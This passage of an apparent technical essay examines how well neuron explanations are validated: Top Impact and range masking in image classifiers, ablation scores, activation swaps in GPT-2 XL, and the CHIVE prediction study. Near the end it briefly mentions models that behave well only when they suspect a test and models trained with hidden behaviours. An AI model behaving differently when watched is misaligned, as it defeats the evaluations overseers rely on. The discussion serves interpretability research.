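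TI(β) = (sum of |*I*| over the fraction β of images with the highest activation) ÷ (sum of |*I*| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. Oikarinen and Weng ablated each neuron in ResNet-50 separately and measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives the average Top Impact.

| Images included | Share of all images | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
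|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses account for about 0.25% of a neuron's total effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for 1.5%. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a neuron's impact is spread "quite evenly" across all inputs, so understanding the neuron requires looking at its whole activation range.

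The same table also supports the opposite emphasis, because each of the top 15 images has 8.6 times the average effect. Together they make up 0.03% of the dataset but account for 0.26% of the effect. In the last group of layers, each has more than ten times the average effect, while an image in the lower half has only about 0.3 times the average, a ratio of about 34. In the first layer that ratio is about two, so "quite evenly" fairly describes that layer, but it does not describe the late layers that most explanation methods target. An analyst with time to look at only 15 images has good reason to choose the top 15, even though they account for little of the total effect.

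The Top Impact of 0.26% is the share of the neuron's effect that comes from the images an analyst looked at, not the share that the explanation accounts for. An analyst may write "snow" after looking at 15 images, but the word also fits many images further down the ranking. To find how much of the effect "snow" accounts for, the analyst would have to add up the impact on every image that shows snow. A low Top Impact therefore means that the explanation could have left something out, but doesn't show that it did.

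### Whether small changes are noise

Top Impact adds up absolute values, so a change counts the same whether the neuron helps or hurts. This can make many tiny changes look important. Suppose a neuron has an impact of 0.01 on each of its top 100 images. Its impact is 0.0001 on half of the other 49,900 images and −0.0001 on the rest. The absolute values add up to 1.00 for the top images and 4.99 for the others, so the top 100 have a Top Impact of only 17%. If we keep the signs, the small changes cancel, and the top 100 images account for the neuron's entire net effect.

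Repeating the ablation would give the same small changes, so they aren't measurement error. But almost any disturbance inside a network changes its loss a little, whether or not the network relies on what the disturbance removed. The accuracy half of the measure is less affected because it counts an image only when a correct answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes correct. Even so, a tiny disturbance can change the answer for an image on which two classes are nearly tied.

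If the changes kept their signs, a neuron that helps the network on 1,000 photographs of dogs and hurts it equally on another 1,000 would seem to have no effect, although it matters on all 2,000. A better check would compare the absolute change from the ablation with the absolute change from an equally small random disturbance to the layer.

The table shows that weak activations have some effect. Ablating a neuron changes nothing on an image where its activation is already zero, so that image adds nothing to the total. The lower half of the images account for 23% of the effect, so the neurons must be active on many of them. It is unclear how much of that 23% reflects something the network has learned to use.

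### Masking one range of activations

La Rosa and colleagues intervened on ranges of activation instead of whole neurons. They masked the activations in one of their five ranges at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction. They reasoned that if the network did not use a range, masking it would never change a prediction.

| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
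| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions. Masking the middle ranges changed almost as many predictions as masking the highest range. This is the most useful result, because the middle ranges mostly have specific labels that a list of top activations would miss.

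As with Top Impact, though, strong activations have a larger effect relative to their number. The lowest range covers roughly a third of all image locations, by the estimate given earlier, but masking it changed fewer predictions than masking the top 0.5%. Range 5 includes that top 0.5%, and masking the rest of the range raised the share of changed predictions by only 0.9 percentage points.

The experiment has no control that masks an equally large random set of activations, so some of the changed predictions could come from images the network was already close to misclassifying. Masking a middle range also creates activation maps that real images may never produce. If a neuron's activation peaks on a car and fades around it, masking the middle range leaves the peak but removes a ring around it. A changed prediction may then reflect how the network reacts to an unfamiliar pattern rather than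 what the middle range normally contributes.

La Rosa and colleagues don't state whether they masked one neuron at a time or a whole layer. Masking one neuron among 512 would be unlikely to change one prediction in eight, so they probably masked a whole layer. If so, the figures describe activation ranges in general and don't show that weak activations matter for any particular neuron.

### Replacing a neuron with its explanation

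Top Impact and range masking measure the neuron's effect without testing an explanation. An ablation score tests the explanation by putting its predictions in the neuron's place. OpenAI used this kind of score for language models in 2023, and Oikarinen and Weng adapted it for image classifiers:

1. Predict the neuron's activation on each image from the explanation, using a SigLIP model to judge which concepts the image shows.
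2. Multiply each prediction by one constant and add another, so that the predictions have the right scale. Choose the constants that give the best score on separate images.
3. Replace the real activation with the scaled prediction, run the rest of the network, and record how far the loss moves from its normal value.
4. Do the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the prediction.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total change from step 3 to the total change from step 4. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the average. The table gives mean results for the last group of layers in ResNet-50. The final column is calculated from the correlation, *r*, and isn't part of the study.

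| Method | Correlation (*r*) | Ablation score | 1 − √(1 − *r*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear Explanations (dataset labels) | 0.29 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.38 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

The best method scored only 0.07, meaning that replacing a neuron's activations with the method's predictions disturbed the model 7% less than replacing them with their average. According to Oikarinen and Weng, OpenAI also found that most explanations scored close to zero when tested on random text.

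These scores are poor, but they add little to what we know from the correlations. If an explanation's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real activations, the best straight-line prediction has a typical error √(1 − *r*²) times as large as the error from always predicting the average. If the change in loss is roughly proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − *r*²). This formula fits the measured scores almost exactly for the two versions of Linear Explanations. It fits less closely for the other methods, perhaps because a few neurons with high correlations raise their average scores. Oikarinen and Weng also report a clear quadratic relationship between the correlation and ablation scores, which is consistent with the formula for small correlations.

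An ablation score of 0.07 therefore mainly reflects how poorly the explanation predicts activations, on a scale where a correlation of 0.38 looks especially weak. It isn't separate evidence that the explanation misses the part of the neuron that matters.

A high ablation score doesn't rule out a partial explanation either. The invented neuron from earlier has a mean activation of 4 on the 400 skiing images that activate it, 1 on the activating dog images and 0.8 on the other activating images. Assume every activating image has its group's mean activation, and the change in loss is proportional to the error in activation. Always predicting the overall average of 0.0215 gives a total error of about 4,257. "Skiing" can instead predict 4 on all 500 skiing images and 0 elsewhere. This gives a total error of 950, with 400 from the inactive skiing images, 350 from the dogs and 200 from the rest.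 The ablation score is 1 − 950 ÷ 4,257, or about 0.78, even though the explanation leaves out 60% of the activating images.

Small changes inflate that score. Half of the 4,257 comes from the 99,000 images where the neuron is inactive, because predicting 0.0215 instead of 0 is slightly wrong on each of them. An explanation gets credit for avoiding those errors even if it describes nothing that activates the neuron.

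### Swapping activations between inputs

Ablation can show that a neuron matters, but not that it carries the information named in its explanation. Removing a neuron might make a model answer a question about years incorrectly even if the neuron carries no information about years. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* therefore also used interchange interventions in its audit of GPT-2 XL, which transfer a neuron's activation from one input to another.

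The paper illustrates the idea with a neuron explained as "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded activation.
3. Check the answer.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the swap had no visible effect. If the model gives an unrelated answer, the swap disturbed the model without transferring the year. Only an answer of 2001 supports the explanation, which makes this a stricter test than ablation.

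The actual experiments used other tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming a country's capital. The researchers chose only tasks for which GPT-2 XL answered every input correctly, and tested each with 256 pairs of prompts. They measured the share of swaps that produced the expected answer.

Because language models spread concepts over many neurons, the researchers swapped groups of neurons together. They ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped between 1% and 100% of them:

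- by the score of an explanation that matched the concept
- by how selectively the neuron activated on the concept's tokens in the test inputs
- at random

Groups of neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups on most tasks. Groups chosen by explanations about numbers did better than random, but far worse than the ranking by activation. Using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit would usually work no better than picking neurons at random.

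The ranking by activation did well, particularly in the first layer, where the top 20% of neurons produced 80% of the effect. Knowing when neurons are active can therefore help find those that affect the output. But this ranking used the test inputs, whereas GPT-4 wrote the explanations from other text, so the gap between the ranking and the explanations is partly due to the difference in data.

Vague explanations may account for some of the failures. The paper notes that an early neuron may detect a number and a later one may compare two numbers, yet the explanation "numerical values" fits both. Explanations that omit some of what activates a neuron can also contribute. One neuron was explained as "small or minor changes" but activated similarly on big or major ones. Swapping its activations between a "minor" sentence and a "major" one would barely change either activation, so the swap couldn't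 transfer the difference in meaning.

The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. A neuron could fail this test even if its explanation were complete and precise. If 100 neurons each carry a small part of the evidence that the year is 2023, for example, swapping one leaves 99 that still indicate 2023. The failure shows only that an analyst can't use the neuron alone to control the answer.

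People may still be able to use an explanation to change a model's output by changing its input. Mu and Andreas used their formulas to create adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes, by inserting words or image patches aimed at particular neurons. They report that this changed model behaviour predictably. This is evidence that the explanations are useful, but weaker evidence that the targeted neurons caused the mistakes, because an inserted patch affects many neurons at once.

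### From one neuron to a chain

An account of how a model works usually involves several neurons. For example, an analyst might claim that one neuron detects snow, a second detects skis, a third combines them, and a fourth raises the score for "ski slope". This account is correct for a given input only if all four explanations are correct for that input.

Consider the inputs on which all four neurons are active, and suppose each explanation fits half of them. How often the whole account holds depends on how the gaps overlap:

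| How the gaps overlap | Inputs on which all four explanations fit |
|---|---|
| All four explanations fail on the same inputs | 50% |
| Each explanation fails independently | 0.5⁴, or about 6% |
| At least one explanation fails on every input | 0% |

Coverage is 0.5 in every row, so an analyst can't determine which row applies from the four separate scores. Higher coverage narrows the range. If each explanation has a coverage of 0.9, the account holds on 60% to 90% of the inputs, and on 66% if the gaps are independent. Longer chains need much better explanations. If a chain has 100 neurons, each explanation has a coverage of 0.99 and the gaps are independent, the account would hold on only 37% of inputs.

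In practice, the gaps probably overlap more than chance would predict. If the analyst explained all four neurons from top activations in the same dataset, all four explanations might describe skiing and leave out dogs. Complete overlap minimizes the number of inputs affected by gaps, but the account still omits half of the inputs, and the analyst can't notice the problem from contradictions between explanations, as they sometimes could if the gaps differed.

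An analyst can estimate how the gaps overlap by drawing random inputs on which all four neurons are active and counting how many fit all four explanations. In 20 such inputs, the expected number is ten if the gaps coincide and about one if they are independent.

A good result would still leave the links between the neurons untested. All four descriptions could fit an input even if the third neuron received no information from the first two. To test a link, the analyst could ablate the first neuron and see whether the third one's activation changes as the account predicts. A count of inputs also gives all failures equal weight, whereas the ResNet-50 results suggest that failures on strongly activating inputs usually matter more.

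### Principal components instead of neurons

If a model spreads its information over many neurons, explaining the most important ones individually may be an inefficient way to describe a layer. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, tested this on AlexNet by comparing its most important neurons with its most important principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in a layer. The first component captures as much of the variation in those activations as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

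The top principal components gave more complete explanations than the top neurons on two measures. The components also strongly affected the network's function, and participants in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret. Dey and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using individual neurons as the basis for explaining networks like AlexNet.

The top principal components capture at least as much of the variation as any other set of the same number of directions, so part of their advantage over neurons follows from their definition. Their effect on the network and the result of the user study are more informative, because neither follows from that definition. A direction with a lot of variation could have had little influence on the output, or have mixed unrelated concepts.

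"Completeness" here means how accurately a set of explanations reflects the network's function, not the coverage of a single explanation. A few components can represent most of a layer even if the phrase describing each one fits only its strongest activations. The study therefore gives a reason to explain units other than neurons in networks like AlexNet, but it doesn't give a reason to trust an explanation based on a component's top images. It also doesn't show that principal components would be the best choice in a modern language model.

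### Predicting how a model's behaviour will change

The most direct test of what explanations contribute is whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a large set of such tests with an automated procedure called CHIVE. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a language model to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and another model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

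In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model, because the code doesn't use the parameters as a maximum and a minimum.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims that an edit would substantially change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

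- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with an automatically written description of each feature.
- A natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to put an activation into words, described the activation at each chosen token.
- An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, responded to the agent's questions.

None of the tools improved the agents' predictions for either main model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was similar with agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with different numbers of tokens and tool calls. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

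The agents did make some use of the tools. For the randomNum function, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating an integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent predict the effect of renaming the parameters. But in other cases, the tools missed relevant information or misled the agent, and this offset the gains.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output almost always described both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour in question. The conversation usually showed both already, but the agent lacked the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

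This means that better coverage might not have been enough to fix partial explanations. Suppose a feature is active on parameter names that suggest a range, and its description covers every activating case. An agent that sees the description learns that the model has represented the names as a range. It doesn't learn whether the model would have made the same mistake without them, because the description covers only when the feature is active, not its effect.

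CHIVE doesn't show that partial explanations caused the failure, because it didn't measure the coverage of the feature descriptions or compare complete descriptions with partial ones. Of the three tools, only the sparse autoencoder depended on fixed descriptions of individual features, and the other two didn't help either. The sparse autoencoder's descriptions may well have been partial, but improving them might not have helped.

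The test also excluded interventions on activations, such as ablation and the swaps used on GPT-2 XL. The correct answers came from changing the prompt and seeing what happened, so an agent that could intervene might have approximated that experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The null result therefore applies only to tools that read activations.

This finding may not carry over to behaviour that is hard to study by editing prompts. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the same work, notes that most of the behaviours were fairly simple. One of the researchers expected interpretability tools to be more useful for questions such as whether a model refrained from causing harm because it suspected a test. Writing a realistic prompt that removes that suspicion can be very difficult, so an analyst may have no behavioural experiment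 to use. The same kinds of tools had also helped in earlier studies where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model.

These are good reasons not to judge the tools in general by CHIVE, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in the harder cases. The post advises treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. That advice applies equally to a feature with a complete explanation.
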